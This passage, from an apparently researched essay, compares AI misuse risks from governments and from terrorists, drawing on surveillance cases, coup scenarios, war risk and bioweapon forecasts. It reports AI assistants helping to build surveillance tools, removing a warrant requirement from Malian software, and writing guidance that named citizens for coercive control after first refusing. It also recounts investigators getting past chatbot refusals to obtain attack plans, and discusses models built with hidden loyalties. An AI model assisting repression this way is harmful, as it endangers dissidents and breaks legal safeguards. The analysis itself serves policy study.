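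Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant had Claude remove the warrant requirement from the component that writes the files. Anthropic banned the account, which ended Claude's part in the design work. The ban did not affect the platform, which runs on local computers with a local AI model. Anthropic reports no arrests made using the platform, though it cites the US State Department and Human Rights Watch as saying that Malian security services have detained and abducted opposition figures and journalists.

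Two linked units in Iran used 16 Claude accounts for similar work. Anthropic is highly confident that both had ties to the country's paramilitary domestic security agencies. One claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year, and it analysed 155,216 tweets to identify 39 opposition accounts. The other, in Qom, built a browser extension that looked like a prayer-times tool but collected social media users' identities. Both units fed a shared system. Each person's file listed their national ID, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and had a tab marked "action". Separately, an Iranian user designed parts of a system that combined number-plate recognition with interception of mobile phone identifiers.

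Claude refused when the two units asked openly for profiling or propaganda, but it helped with many of the software tools, perhaps because much of the code resembled ordinary programming.

The Chinese cases show most clearly how AI reduces the number of people a government needs. One unit that gathers intelligence on religious groups used to have many teams of analysts. Anthropic says it is now a single office that uses AI to produce thousands of investigations a month. In another case, Claude at first refused to write a report on suppressing unrest, but after more prompting it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which included coercive interrogation and close monitoring.

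Governments can sometimes reach people who have left the country. One operator, probably a contractor for Chinese state security, used Claude to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria, looking for people with relatives still in Xinjiang whom the Chinese authorities could threaten. The operator knew no Arabic, so Claude drafted the messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies.

Private groups also conduct surveillance. A network linked to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition movement, collected posts from more than 500 social media channels and compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran. But the movement cannot arrest the people it profiles. Surveillance does the most harm when those conducting it have police and prisons, so the danger comes mainly from governments.

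None of these governments needed AI to begin spying on its citizens. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, watched some 16 million people with about 91,000 employees and even more informers. Informers could report what somebody said over dinner, which phone surveillance usually misses. But few governments could have copied such labour-intensive methods, whereas Mali, one of the world's poorer countries, needed one consultant with a Claude subscription.

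### Deaths caused by governments and by terrorists

The political scientist Rudolph Rummel used the term democide for the intentional killing of unarmed people by governments. On his website, *20th Century Democide*, he estimated the total for 1900 to 1999 at 262 million. He had raised it from 174 million by adding 38 million deaths from the Chinese famine of 1958–62, which he had come to regard as intentional, and 50 million deaths under colonial rule.

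Terrorists have killed far fewer people than governments have. The Global Terrorism Database at the University of Maryland recorded more than 310,000 deaths between 1970 and 2014, according to Knoema. The university reported nearly 23,000 deaths in 2018 and about 20,300 in 2019. The database includes attackers who died and excludes terrorism by states, according to Our World in Data's *Terrorism deaths*.

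These figures cover different periods, so yearly averages give a fairer comparison. Rummel's total averages about 2.6 million deaths a year and the terrorism total about 6,900, a ratio of roughly 380 to one.

Rummel's numbers are probably too high. Harff, a political scientist who studies genocide, found that Rummel almost always chose figures skewed towards the highest guesses. He counted about 3.2 million victims in Cambodia over two decades. Harff first estimated 1.9 to 3 million for the Khmer Rouge years, then lowered her estimates after finding a CIA demographic study that suggested 1.2 to 1.3 million. Dulić (2004), in *Tito's Slaughterhouse*, showed that Rummel's figures for communist Yugoslavia relied largely on hearsay and on highly biased authors. Rummel assumed that overestimates and underestimates would cancel out, but Dulić objected that this does not work when the two are far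 apart.

The errors would have to be very large to change the comparison. If Rummel's total were ten times too high, governments would still have killed about 38 times as many people a year as terrorists. By Harff's count, Nazi Germany's genocide of Jews, Roma and others killed about 5.5 million people, about 18 times as many as terrorists killed in 45 years.

A better objection is that Rummel counted rebels and warlords who controlled territory as de facto governments. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which records deliberate killings of civilians by organised groups, counts them separately from governments. Its figures for 2024, reported in that year's edition of PRIO's *Conflict Trends*, show that 14 governments and 35 non-state groups carried out such killings, and that the non-state groups caused most of the deaths.

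The total then rose from about 14,200 to 76,500 in 2025, the highest since 1994, the year of the Rwandan genocide. Uppsala University attributes the rise mainly to events in El Fasher, a Sudanese city that the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) captured that October. Therese Pettersson of the Uppsala programme told KNAU (2026) that governments also killed civilians that year. She named Syria, where there were massacres on the coast and in the south, and Tanzania, where protesters died after an election.

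The Rapid Support Forces (RSF) count as a non-state actor because they are fighting Sudan's army, but they resemble a state much more than a terrorist cell. Sudan's government set them up in 2013, they have tens of thousands of fighters, and they rule a large part of the country. The Uppsala figures also leave out civilians who die in fighting between armed forces or from hunger, which lowers the toll attributed to governments at war. In most of these cases, the killers had an army or police force and controlled the place where their victims lived, whether or not other countries recognised them as a government.

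This history shows what governments have done to people who could not fight back, but it is weaker evidence of what AI would add. Governments shot prisoners and starved provinces without AI, whereas terrorists may have killed so few people because they lacked the ability, which AI could change. AI might even reduce the number of people a repressive government kills, since rulers who can find ten organisers early have less reason to fire on a crowd later. Their citizens would then survive but lose their freedom. One of the value judgements implicit in H is whether that counts as a smaller catastrophe.

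### Seizing power without followers

Even a dictator needs many people to cooperate. In August 1991, Communist hardliners sent tanks into Moscow to take over the Soviet government. Their elite troops refused to storm the building where the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, was holding out, and the coup collapsed within three days.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of the soldiers and officials who might refuse. It describes three ways this could happen. A leader could insist on AI systems that obey that leader personally, even against the law. Someone at an AI company could hide a secret loyalty in models that the army and the civil service later adopt. Or a few people could have sole use of AI much better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and weapons design, giving them the equivalent of a huge expert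 staff.

Suppose a coup needs 40 commanders and each has a 90% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all 40 obey is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. If AI does the work of 35 of them, the chance that the other five obey is 59%. Real officers do not decide independently, because many wait to see which side is winning. This could raise the chance of a successful coup above 1.5%, but a few early refusals can also make the rest change sides. AI systems that all take orders from one person would not wait to see which side is winning.

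AI has begun to replace some of the people a ruler needs. The Chinese religious affairs office already manages with far fewer analysts. Police and soldiers are much harder to replace, and the autonomous drones that the Russian freelancers were designing had been tested only in simulation and on circuit boards. Anyone attempting a coup this year would still need many armed people.

Amodei uses a similar argument to explain why he worries about different actors for different kinds of misuse. To seize power, an actor has to become stronger than everyone else combined, so the main threat comes from actors that are already powerful or closest to the best AI. But even a weak actor can cause enormous destruction when attacking is much easier than defending, as he thinks it is in biology. The main threat then comes from the most numerous kind of attacker.

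Amodei lists four tools for seizing or keeping power: autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and AI advice on strategy. He worries most about their use by China's Communist Party, then by democracies with advanced AI, then by other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and finally by AI companies.

The distinction is useful, but governments can also cause destruction. The Soviet Union prepared smallpox as a weapon, and a large state could release a disease more effectively than any small group.

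Coups are also hard to classify as state or non-state misuse. A president who uses the army to cancel an election is a state actor, but a general who overthrows the president, or an AI company executive who takes control of the country, acts without the government's orders and is therefore a non-state actor until the attempt succeeds. Keeping dangerous models away from the public would not stop the general or the executive, however, because they already work inside powerful institutions.

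The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that some critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, while others point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Amodei has a commercial interest in how governments treat his rivals, especially Chinese ones, which is a reason to be careful with his ranking of countries. That interest is a weaker reason to reject his underlying argument, because Davidson and colleagues also make it and it leads him to list companies like his own as a danger.

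Fear of terrorists could also make a seizure of power easier. Futurism quotes Amodei's warning that an overreaction to AI-driven terrorism could lead to "an autocratic surveillance state". A government that read everyone's messages to find anyone planning an epidemic would have built most of the surveillance system a later ruler would need to find dissidents.

### How AI could start a war

A government that misjudges its rivals can start a war that deterrence should have prevented. AI could make this kind of mistake more likely by speeding up decisions, exposing hidden forces, or leading one side to believe that the other is about to gain a permanent lead.

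The risk from speed is clearest in false alarms, such as the Soviet one that Stanislav Petrov correctly dismissed in 1983. If there were 30 serious false alarms in a century, and each had a one-in-1,000 chance of leading a government to launch its missiles, the chance of at least one such launch would be about 3%. If governments gave themselves less time to check, and the chance per alarm rose to one in 100, the total would be about 26%. A launch caused by a faulty machine would be an accident rather than misuse, but a leader who ordered a strike because of bad advice from an AI system would be using AI deliberately. AI could also reduce the risk by comparing radar and satellite data faster than people can, but that benefit would disappear if governments used the time saved to launch sooner.

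Amodei shares other analysts' fear that AI could find nuclear submarines, and adds that it might manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons or disable the satellites that detect launches. An Iranian user has already tried to track ships by simpler means, compiling handbooks for targeting American naval forces with Claude's help. The handbooks drew on public sources, including satellite imagery, ship and aircraft transponder codes, and captions on military photographs. This is a real danger to surface ships, which are hard to hide, but it is poor evidence that AI could find submarines, which seldom surface on patrol and do not broadcast their position.

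A government that fears a rival will gain a decisive lead expects a greater loss, L, from doing nothing, so its leaders may prefer a war now to submission later. The same fear is behind proposals to sabotage AI projects. The leading country may also be tempted to use its advantage against others. Amodei doubts that a government would use nuclear weapons against a drone invasion, even one that might conquer it. He also suggests that one country could gain control of another through surveillance and propaganda, without doing anything that clearly called for a nuclear response.

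A defence researcher in China used Claude to build war-planning software, with about 16 modules for jamming an enemy's radar and suppressing its air defences, and revised the whole suite through 12 versions. The software ranked targets by value and vulnerability, and assigned jamming aircraft to them over campaigns lasting several days. Partway through the project, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, an early-warning radar, Patriot missile batteries and major air bases. Anthropic linked the researcher to several Chinese institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences.

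This does not show that China has decided to attack. Armed forces plan for many wars they never fight, and the Chinese military has planned for one over Taiwan for decades. Anthropic does not say that any commander has used the software. The researcher was also running another model on an internal network, so the work could probably have continued without Claude.

The more general danger is that software like this may make leaders overconfident. Suppose a government values conquering an island at 60. It sees a 50% chance that the island's powerful ally will fight, which would mean a loss of 80, so its expected loss is 40. If the true chance of success is 40%, the expected gain is 24 and the government should hold back. If a simulation puts the chance at 80%, the expected gain appears to be 48 and it attacks. A detailed model with exact figures for each radar may be harder for a minister to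 question than the optimistic plans generals have always been able to produce, and an AI adviser that tends to agree with its user would make the overconfidence worse.

Restraint between states already seems to be weakening. According to the latest edition of PRIO's *Conflict trends*, the number of international conflicts rose from four in 2024 to eight in 2025, which Uppsala calls a record. There is no sign that AI caused the increase. Most of these conflicts were small compared with a war between nuclear powers, but each gives leaders another chance to misjudge an opponent.

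### Elections, survival and recovery

People who worry more about terrorists can point out that many governments answer to courts, parliaments and voters. Rummel argued that checking power through democratic freedoms would end democide. Harff replied that democracy only makes mass killing less likely. In 1989–90, Sri Lanka's elected government authorised military squads to hunt down members and suspected supporters of a rebel party, and the squads killed between 13,000 and 30,000 people. Harff also noted that Saudi Arabia, one of the world's most authoritarian states, executes hundreds of people, not millions.

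Democratic checks are valuable but imperfect, and AI could weaken them. A law against turning the army on citizens works partly because officers know the law and some will refuse to break it. Amodei warns that a government might get around such safeguards because AI tools need so few operators. In Mali, one person with a coding assistant removed a legal safeguard from the software. Mali has been under military rule since 2020, so this did not test a working democracy, but a democracy that relied on similar software would need someone independent to inspect it.

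Governments also want to survive, so there is good reason to expect them to avoid fighting a nuclear war or releasing a contagious disease that could spread to their own people. A deliberately released pandemic is therefore less likely to come from a state than from a cult that welcomes the end of the world. But the desire to survive can also encourage repression. Rulers who expect prison or death if they lose office may see mass arrests as the safest choice, and foreign governments seldom punish repression severely enough to change their minds.

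The most serious reply is that people can recover from repression, whereas nobody can bring back the victims of a pandemic. In October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and East German forces let them pass. The Berlin Wall fell a month later, despite the Stasi's surveillance. Many other dictatorships have ended within a few decades. Those that killed on a large scale also did irreversible harm, but most of their citizens, or their citizens' children, lived to see better conditions.

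That recovery depended partly on armed men who decided not to shoot, and AI might replace such men. If a regime has a 5% chance of falling each year, it lasts 20 years on average. If AI cut the chance to 0.5%, the average would be 200 years. For comparison, Europe lost perhaps a third or more of its people to the Black Death and took well over a century to regain its earlier population. Rivalry between great powers would not necessarily help because, as Amodei points out, several AI-equipped autocracies could deter one another while each kept its own population powerless.

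Nobody knows whether AI could make a regime that durable. Economic failure, a succession struggle or a lost war might still bring it down, and AI tools could also help its opponents organise. For now, the governments in Anthropic's report still need officers to make arrests and soldiers to face crowds, so repression remains more reversible than a pandemic. It will become harder to reverse if machines take over those jobs.

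## Estimating and comparing the two risks

Nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened, but multiplying rough guesses together helps show which guesses matter most. For biological attacks, whether states or non-state groups pose the greater risk depends mainly on how many people an average non-state attack could kill and how willing states are to attack.

### A worked comparison

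This example uses invented numbers. Suppose ten states are capable of a catastrophic biological attack. Each has a 0.001 chance of attacking in a given year, and an attack has a 0.5 chance of success. The formula for expected harm gives 10 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.005 successful attacks a year, or one every 200 years. Suppose also that 1,000 non-state actors are willing to attack in a given year, that each has a 0.0001 chance of being capable, and that a capable one has a 0.05 chance of success. The result is the same, 1,000 × 0.0001 × 0.05 = 0.005 successful attacks a year.

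Each of these non-state actors is 1,000 times as willing to attack as a state, and there are 100 times as many of them, but they carry out no more successful attacks than states do because so few are capable. The table shows what happens when AI multiplies the share who are capable by ten, and then when other assumptions change too. A state attack is assumed to kill 10 million people, while a non-state attack is assumed to kill 100,000 in the first two rows and 10 million in the last three.

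| Assumptions | State attacks a year | Non-state attacks a year | Deaths a year from states | Deaths a year from non-state actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.005 | 0.005 | 50,000 | 500 |
| AI | 0.005 | 0.05 | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| AI and a contagious agent | 0.005 | 0.05 | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| The same, with states ten times as willing | 0.05 | 0.05 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| The same, with states a tenth as willing | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 5,000 | 500,000 |

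With AI, non-state attacks become ten times as frequent as state attacks, but each state attack kills 100 times as many people, so states still cause ten times as many deaths. Non-state groups would cause more deaths than states if a contagious agent made their attacks as deadly as state attacks, or if their average attack killed more than 1 million people, a tenth of the toll of a state attack.

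A contagious agent might also make most governments less willing to attack, because they would fear the disease spreading to their own people. This makes the last row more plausible than the one above it. A government that had secretly vaccinated its population might be less cautious.

In the example, states get no help from AI. All ten are already capable and succeed half the time, so a higher success rate could at most double the estimated risk from states. AI could raise that risk further by making states more willing to attack. If it made a release much harder to trace, a state's yearly chance of attacking might increase many times over.

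The table also leaves out war with other weapons. Suppose the chance of a nuclear war is 1% a year, such a war would kill 100 million people, and governments' use of AI raises the chance to 1.1%. That adds 100,000 expected deaths a year (0.001 × 100 million), twice the toll from state biological attacks in the second row. If AI raised the chance to 1.5%, the extra deaths would equal the 500,000 from non-state actors using a contagious agent. A comparison limited to biology can make states look much safer than they are.

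### Extrapolating from past attacks

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) estimates the risks from bioterrorism and biological warfare separately. For terrorism, it relies on an earlier count of 42 incidents between 1972 and 2014, about one a year, of which only the anthrax letters killed anyone. For states, it finds 18 uses or possible uses of biological weapons between 1915 and 2000, roughly one every five years. It halves that rate because many of the cases occurred during wars between great powers, which are rare.

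On their figures, about 100 terrorist or criminal incidents would occur in a century, each killing one to ten people. Ten acts of biological warfare would kill 100 to 1,000 people each, and one more would kill 10,000 to 100,000. Terrorism and crime would therefore kill 100 to 1,000 people in total and warfare 11,000 to 110,000, so states would cause about 110 times as many deaths.

For human extinction, the same paper puts terrorism ahead. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that death tolls follow a power law, in which the chance of an event falls by a fixed ratio each time the toll rises tenfold:

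P(more than x deaths) = x^(−α)

Earlier studies estimated the power-law exponent α at about 0.5 for chemical and biological terrorism and 0.41 for wars. The chance that a terrorist attack kills more than 5 billion people is then about 14 in a million. Assuming one attack a year and a 10% chance that a toll that high leads to extinction, the yearly extinction risk from terrorism is 1.4 in a million. For a war, the chance of a toll that high is about 100 in a million. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one new war every two years, a 10% chance that biological weapons cause the deaths, and the same 10% chance of extinction. The yearly extinction risk from war is then 0.5 in a million, about a third of the figure for terrorism.

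The result depends heavily on these assumptions. If biological weapons caused the deaths in a little over a quarter of such extreme wars instead of a tenth, the two risks would be equal. Raising α for terrorism from 0.5 to 0.55 would also make the risk from war slightly greater, and there have been too few chemical and biological attacks to measure α that precisely. The paper's example of an attack with more than 1,000 casualties is Aum's, which injured thousands but killed few people. If the injured count towards the slope, the estimated chance of mass death is too high.

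With such a small α in the power law, the average death toll also depends almost entirely on the largest possible toll. If α is 0.5 and the largest possible toll is M, the average number of deaths per attack is about 2√M. That is about 60 deaths if no attack can kill more than 1,000 people, 2,000 if the limit is 1 million, and 141,000 if it is 5 billion. Past attacks provide almost no information about the limit.

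Millett and Snyder-Beattie call their estimates first guesses and say the estimates leave out the main source of future risk, which is technology that lets many more people make advanced biological weapons. Their paper is evidence that rare disasters matter more than common small attacks, but it is weaker evidence about who would cause those disasters.

### What forecasters expect

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) included separate questions on state and non-state attacks. Its participants were 89 superforecasters, who have strong records in short-range forecasting, and 80 experts. Only 14 of the experts specialised in biological risks, and eight of those were graduate students, according to Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* The table gives the median number of biological attacks that each group expected by 2050.

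| Deaths per attack | Biorisk experts: state | Biorisk experts: non-state | Superforecasters: state | Superforecasters: non-state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 | 1.4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.038 |

Superforecasters thought states and non-state actors were equally likely to kill 1,000 people, but they expected states to carry out about four times as many of the largest attacks as non-state actors. This is consistent with non-state actors being more willing than states to carry out attacks but less capable of doing so.

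The experts' median of zero is harder to interpret. At least half of them expected no such attack, yet their median estimate of the chance that engineered pathogens would wipe out humanity by 2100 was 1%. Williams suggests that participants may not have connected their answers to the two questions, or that the experts were thinking of other dangers, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen itself. Only seven biorisk experts completed the final survey on extinction.

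The superforecasters' figures for the largest attacks, spread over the 28 years to 2050, come to about 0.005 a year for states and 0.0014 for non-state actors. The figure for states happens to match the one in the worked example. But the tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so these forecasts probably account for little of the help AI now gives attackers.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a later survey, which asked 46 experts in biosecurity or biology and 22 skilled forecasters about AI directly. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants did not expect AI to do that until after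 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025.

These headline figures do not separate states from non-state groups. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Such measures would do little to stop a government with its own models and laboratories, so the experts apparently attributed most of the increase to non-state actors, partly because the question was about non-experts.

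Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 forecasters before and after the results of the laboratory trial with 153 novices came out. The median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. The virologists had expected 40% of the novices with AI to finish the three central tasks, but only 5% did. Among the forecasters who answered both times, the median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they saw the results.

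Forecasters have underestimated AI on written tests and overestimated it in the laboratory. Parry and colleagues counted laboratory accidents as human-caused outbreaks, so their figures cannot show which kind of attacker is more dangerous.

### A model of lone attackers

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, by Righetti (2025), a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, used a calculation much like the worked example. It covered only epidemics that are started by individuals or groups of up to five people and kill more than 10,000. The model starts with the number of people at each level of training. It then estimates how many could make a virus without being stopped, how many of those would try in a given year, how often an attempt would start an epidemic, and how many people would die.

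Righetti asked what would happen if AI enabled another 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or technology to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helped them plan an attack. Without new safeguards, the number of people able to carry out such an attack would rise from about 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave somewhat lower figures, with the yearly chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6%.

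The number of capable people rises elevenfold in this model, but the risk of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, because Righetti assumes that capable people with laboratory biology doctorates are more likely to attempt an attack than those with less training. In the baseline, they try at ten times the rate of science graduates. Amodei expects the reverse, that the most skilled people have the least reason to want mass death. If he is right, Righetti's model understates how much AI would increase the risk.

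Righetti's 90% range for expected deaths with AI runs from 1,200 to 305,000 a year, with a central estimate of 14,000. The average can be well above that estimate because the worst possibilities raise it. If the uncertainty followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average would be about 58,000.

The model excludes governments and larger groups such as Aum, so it cannot show by itself whether states or non-state actors pose the greater risk. Combining it with the superforecasters' estimates gives a rough comparison. They expected 0.038 non-state attacks killing more than 100,000 people each by 2050. If AI made such attacks seven times as likely, the number would rise to 0.27, more than the 0.15 they expected from states. State attacks would then have to kill about 1.8 times as many people on average as non-state attacks for states to remain the greater danger.

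That calculation applies a ratio for lone attackers to all non-state groups, and it assumes that AI does not make state attacks more likely. It is too crude to support a ranking, but it suggests that the two biological risks could be fairly close.

### Estimates that combine different attackers

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 AI experts, conducted in three rounds in late 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and can revise their own. On average, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks by 2030 at 21%, or 12% if governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions.

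The category includes both national programmes for autonomous weapons and lone individuals misusing ordinary AI tools, so the 21% cannot be divided between states and non-state actors. It also covers outcomes other than mass death, since the experts could count more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to rights and democracy. The theft of $6.3 billion from Binance in October 2026 was about one-sixteenth of the financial threshold.

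The concentration of power category is closer to misuse by governments, though it also covers companies. The experts gave it an 18% chance of catastrophe. The statistical ranges for the two categories overlap too much for the survey to support ranking one above the other. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that lasting authoritarian rule might belong at the same level as more than 100 million deaths on their scale of harm. If so, the concentration of power could be the greater danger even though its estimated probability is lower.

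The percentages may be too high, because the experts rated only risks within their own fields and some had nominated themselves for the survey. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which specialists gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters did. Forecasting tournaments produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but they defined a catastrophe as more than 800 million deaths, which is a far stricter standard.

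The August 2026 paper *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* breaks the risk of catastrophic terrorism into attempt rate × success rate × severity. It describes in words, without multiplying numbers, how wars outside the great powers, together with AI, might change each factor. According to the paper, fighters who learn skills in war zones are "highly likely" to raise the success rate as AI advances, but unlikely to raise the attempt rate. AI-assisted planning will probably raise both. The effect on severity is less certain because attackers still need materials and have to get past security.

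These phrases express confidence that a factor will rise, but not by how much. A 1% increase and a tenfold increase could both be "highly likely". The paper treats non-state terrorism separately, but its broader category of smaller conflicts includes wars between minor states as well as rebels and proxies. It also doesn't estimate the risk of great-power war. Its argument that researchers should not assume smaller conflicts matter much less seems reasonable, but it cannot establish which matters more.

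The paper also argues that smaller conflicts can draw in great powers, so a non-state attack could do most of its harm indirectly. Suppose one in 100 successful non-state attacks led to a war that killed 100 million people. That would add 1 million expected deaths to each attack. In the second row of the worked example, the non-state total would rise from 5,000 to 55,000 a year, slightly above the 50,000 for states, although governments would cause most of those 55,000 deaths.

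### Few cases and incomplete records

No non-state biological attack is known to have killed more than 1,000 people. Williams counts only one case of a state killing that many with biological weapons in the 20th century, Japan's use of disease in China. With so few cases, a wide range of rates is possible. If non-state attacks on that scale happened at an average rate of 0.05 a year, the increased rate in the worked example, there would still be about an 8% chance of seeing none in 50 years.

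Even the number of small attacks is uncertain. *From pandemics to preparedness* gives 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents from 1970 to 2019, fewer than the 42 incidents that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used for a shorter period. Other estimates they cite for terrorism and ordinary crime together range from 0.35 to 3.5 incidents a year. Some lists include threats and hoaxes, which are weak evidence of anyone's ability to kill.

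Attack rates can also change quickly when a weapon becomes easier to use. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from five in 2020 to 233 in 2022, according to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*. A forecast based on the 2020 figure would have been badly wrong within two years. Biological weapons are much harder to make than armed drones, but if AI removed the main obstacle to making them, a long period without attacks would be equally poor evidence about future risk.

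Secrecy makes it hard to know how many states to include in the calculation. The US State Department currently attributes offensive biological programmes to two countries. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected that experts would suspect seven countries of having such programmes by 2050, and the median biorisk expert expected 10.5. Using two states instead of ten in the worked example would cut their expected toll from 50,000 to 10,000 a year. A government could also pass off an attack as a natural outbreak, so the historical record may undercount state attacks.

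Private groups can go unnoticed too. Aum sprayed what it hoped were biological weapons around Tokyo for years without the authorities realising. Police and intelligence services may also keep some foiled plots secret, so outsiders cannot tell how many groups tried and failed.

AI companies' reports offer more recent evidence, but each covers only the misuse that one company detected on its own products, so comparing the two groups this way can mislead. Suppose 100 state teams and 100 private groups are using AI to work on weapons. Eighty of the state teams use their government's own models. The other 20 use one company's model, but they hide well and the company catches only 10% of them. Sixty of the private groups use the same company's model, and it catches half of them. The company would find two state teams and 30 private groups, even though the two groups were equal in number.

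If the company then published its five most sophisticated cases, both state teams might be among them. In that case, states would account for 40% of the published cases, compared with 6% of the detected cases and half of the actual misuse.

Anthropic's reports may misrepresent both risks, because its records exclude governments that run their own models and it chose which biology cases to publish. It can count the accounts it bans, but not the state and private misusers it fails to detect.

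Even a complete record of misuse would mostly cover research and planning. It could help show who is seeking a weapon, but it would provide much less evidence about whether an attack would succeed or how many people it would kill.

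## Which measures work against which actors, and what to put first

Most of the safeguards that AI companies and governments have adopted work best against amateurs, and few would stop a government. Someone who doesn't know which attacker is the greater danger can still set priorities by comparing how well each safeguard works against each attacker. The ratings below are rough judgements. "Skilled group" means a private group with a few trained scientists or hackers, and "public-health resilience" means spotting and treating an outbreak fast enough to limit it.

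| Measure | Novices | Skilled groups | Proxies | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and account bans | Strong | Some | Some | Weak |
| Identity checks for sensitive uses | Strong | Some | Weak | Weak |
| DNA-order screening | Strong | Some | Some | Weak |
| Protecting model files from theft | Strong | Strong | Some | Some |
| Chip tracking | None | Weak | Weak | Some |
| Limits on open-weight models | Strong | Strong | Some | Weak |
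| Attribution | Weak | Some | Some | Strong |
| Public-health resilience | Limits harm | Limits harm | Limits harm | Limits harm, may deter |

Most of the measures rated weak against states are weak because a government can make for itself what a company refuses to supply.

### Refusals, identity checks and DNA orders

Refusals and account bans stop people who give up easily. When the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) asked four chatbots for attack plans, its prompts triggered safeguards, such as refusals or account suspensions, on all four. But GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that its investigators got around the safeguards and obtained each plan in under 12 hours. The information was already public, so the chatbots mainly saved time.

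Filters should do better against long projects than against single questions, because every request gives the company another chance to notice. If a plot needs 50 risky requests and each has a 2% chance of bringing the account to a human reviewer, the chance that a reviewer sees the account is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. But this helps only if the user cannot go elsewhere, as the reseller's customers in the chikungunya case could.

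Identity checks let a company refuse strangers without cutting off vaccine researchers. Anthropic uses them for the less restricted version of Mythos 5.2, which biomedical organisations have to apply for. They are weak against a government, which can put forward real scientists at a real institute, and they would not have stopped Bruce Ivins, whose credentials were genuine. They also depend on who does the checking, and many of the firms that vetted Anthropic's contractors were not competent to do it.

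DNA-order screening controls materials instead of knowledge, so it still helps if the attacker has a downloaded model with no filters. The supplier checks who the customer is and whether the sequence is dangerous. Sherwood-Randall's *Deterrence by Resilience* (Harvard's Belfer Center, August 2026) recommends that US law require both checks. Suppliers would judge a sequence by its function, which matters because an AI-designed sequence may not closely resemble any known pathogen. The rules would also cover benchtop machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory.

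In Goldsmith's interview about the report, *Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall on Bioweapons in the Age of AI*, Sherwood-Randall singles out cloud laboratories, which run experiments to order and might accept an order from an AI agent without a person checking it. These laboratories could supply the hands-on skill that most of the novices in the 2025 laboratory trial lacked, so checking their customers may be more useful than adding another filter to a chatbot.

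A state with its own DNA synthesizers can ignore these measures. A proxy could get DNA from its sponsor, but the sponsor would then be more likely to leave evidence.

### Model files and chips

Someone who steals a model's files can run it without the developer's filters, and the developer cannot take it back. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) summarises RAND's five tiers of potential thieves. From lowest to highest, they are amateurs; lone professionals with a few weeks and up to $10,000; crime syndicates and insiders; ordinary operations by the world's leading hacking institutions; and those institutions' top-priority operations. RAND's security levels match these tiers, so a developer can choose which thieves it means to stop.

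Security that stops crime syndicates and insiders would keep a model from nearly every private group. Google DeepMind's safety framework argues that the people a model would help most with weapons are unlikely to be as capable of stealing one as a crime syndicate. That is probably true, but they could use a model that someone else stole. A government, for example, could steal a model and then lose control of its copy. If five companies hold comparable models, and each has a 5% chance a year of losing one to a foreign intelligence service, there is about a 23% chance each year that at least one company does.

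Chip tracking is meant to keep advanced chips away from banned buyers. In one method, a server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. If a chip sold to a company in Texas never replies quickly to a server in Texas, somebody may have smuggled it abroad.

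This could slow a state that needs foreign chips to train its own models. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* notes that the Chinese company Huawei can make only a fraction of the advanced chips that American factories can. The same measure would do very little about a terrorist group, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K3 in July with 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model. At half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes, which about ten large AI chips can hold. *The Closing Window* (2026) judges it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on a cluster that nobody monitors.

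### Attribution

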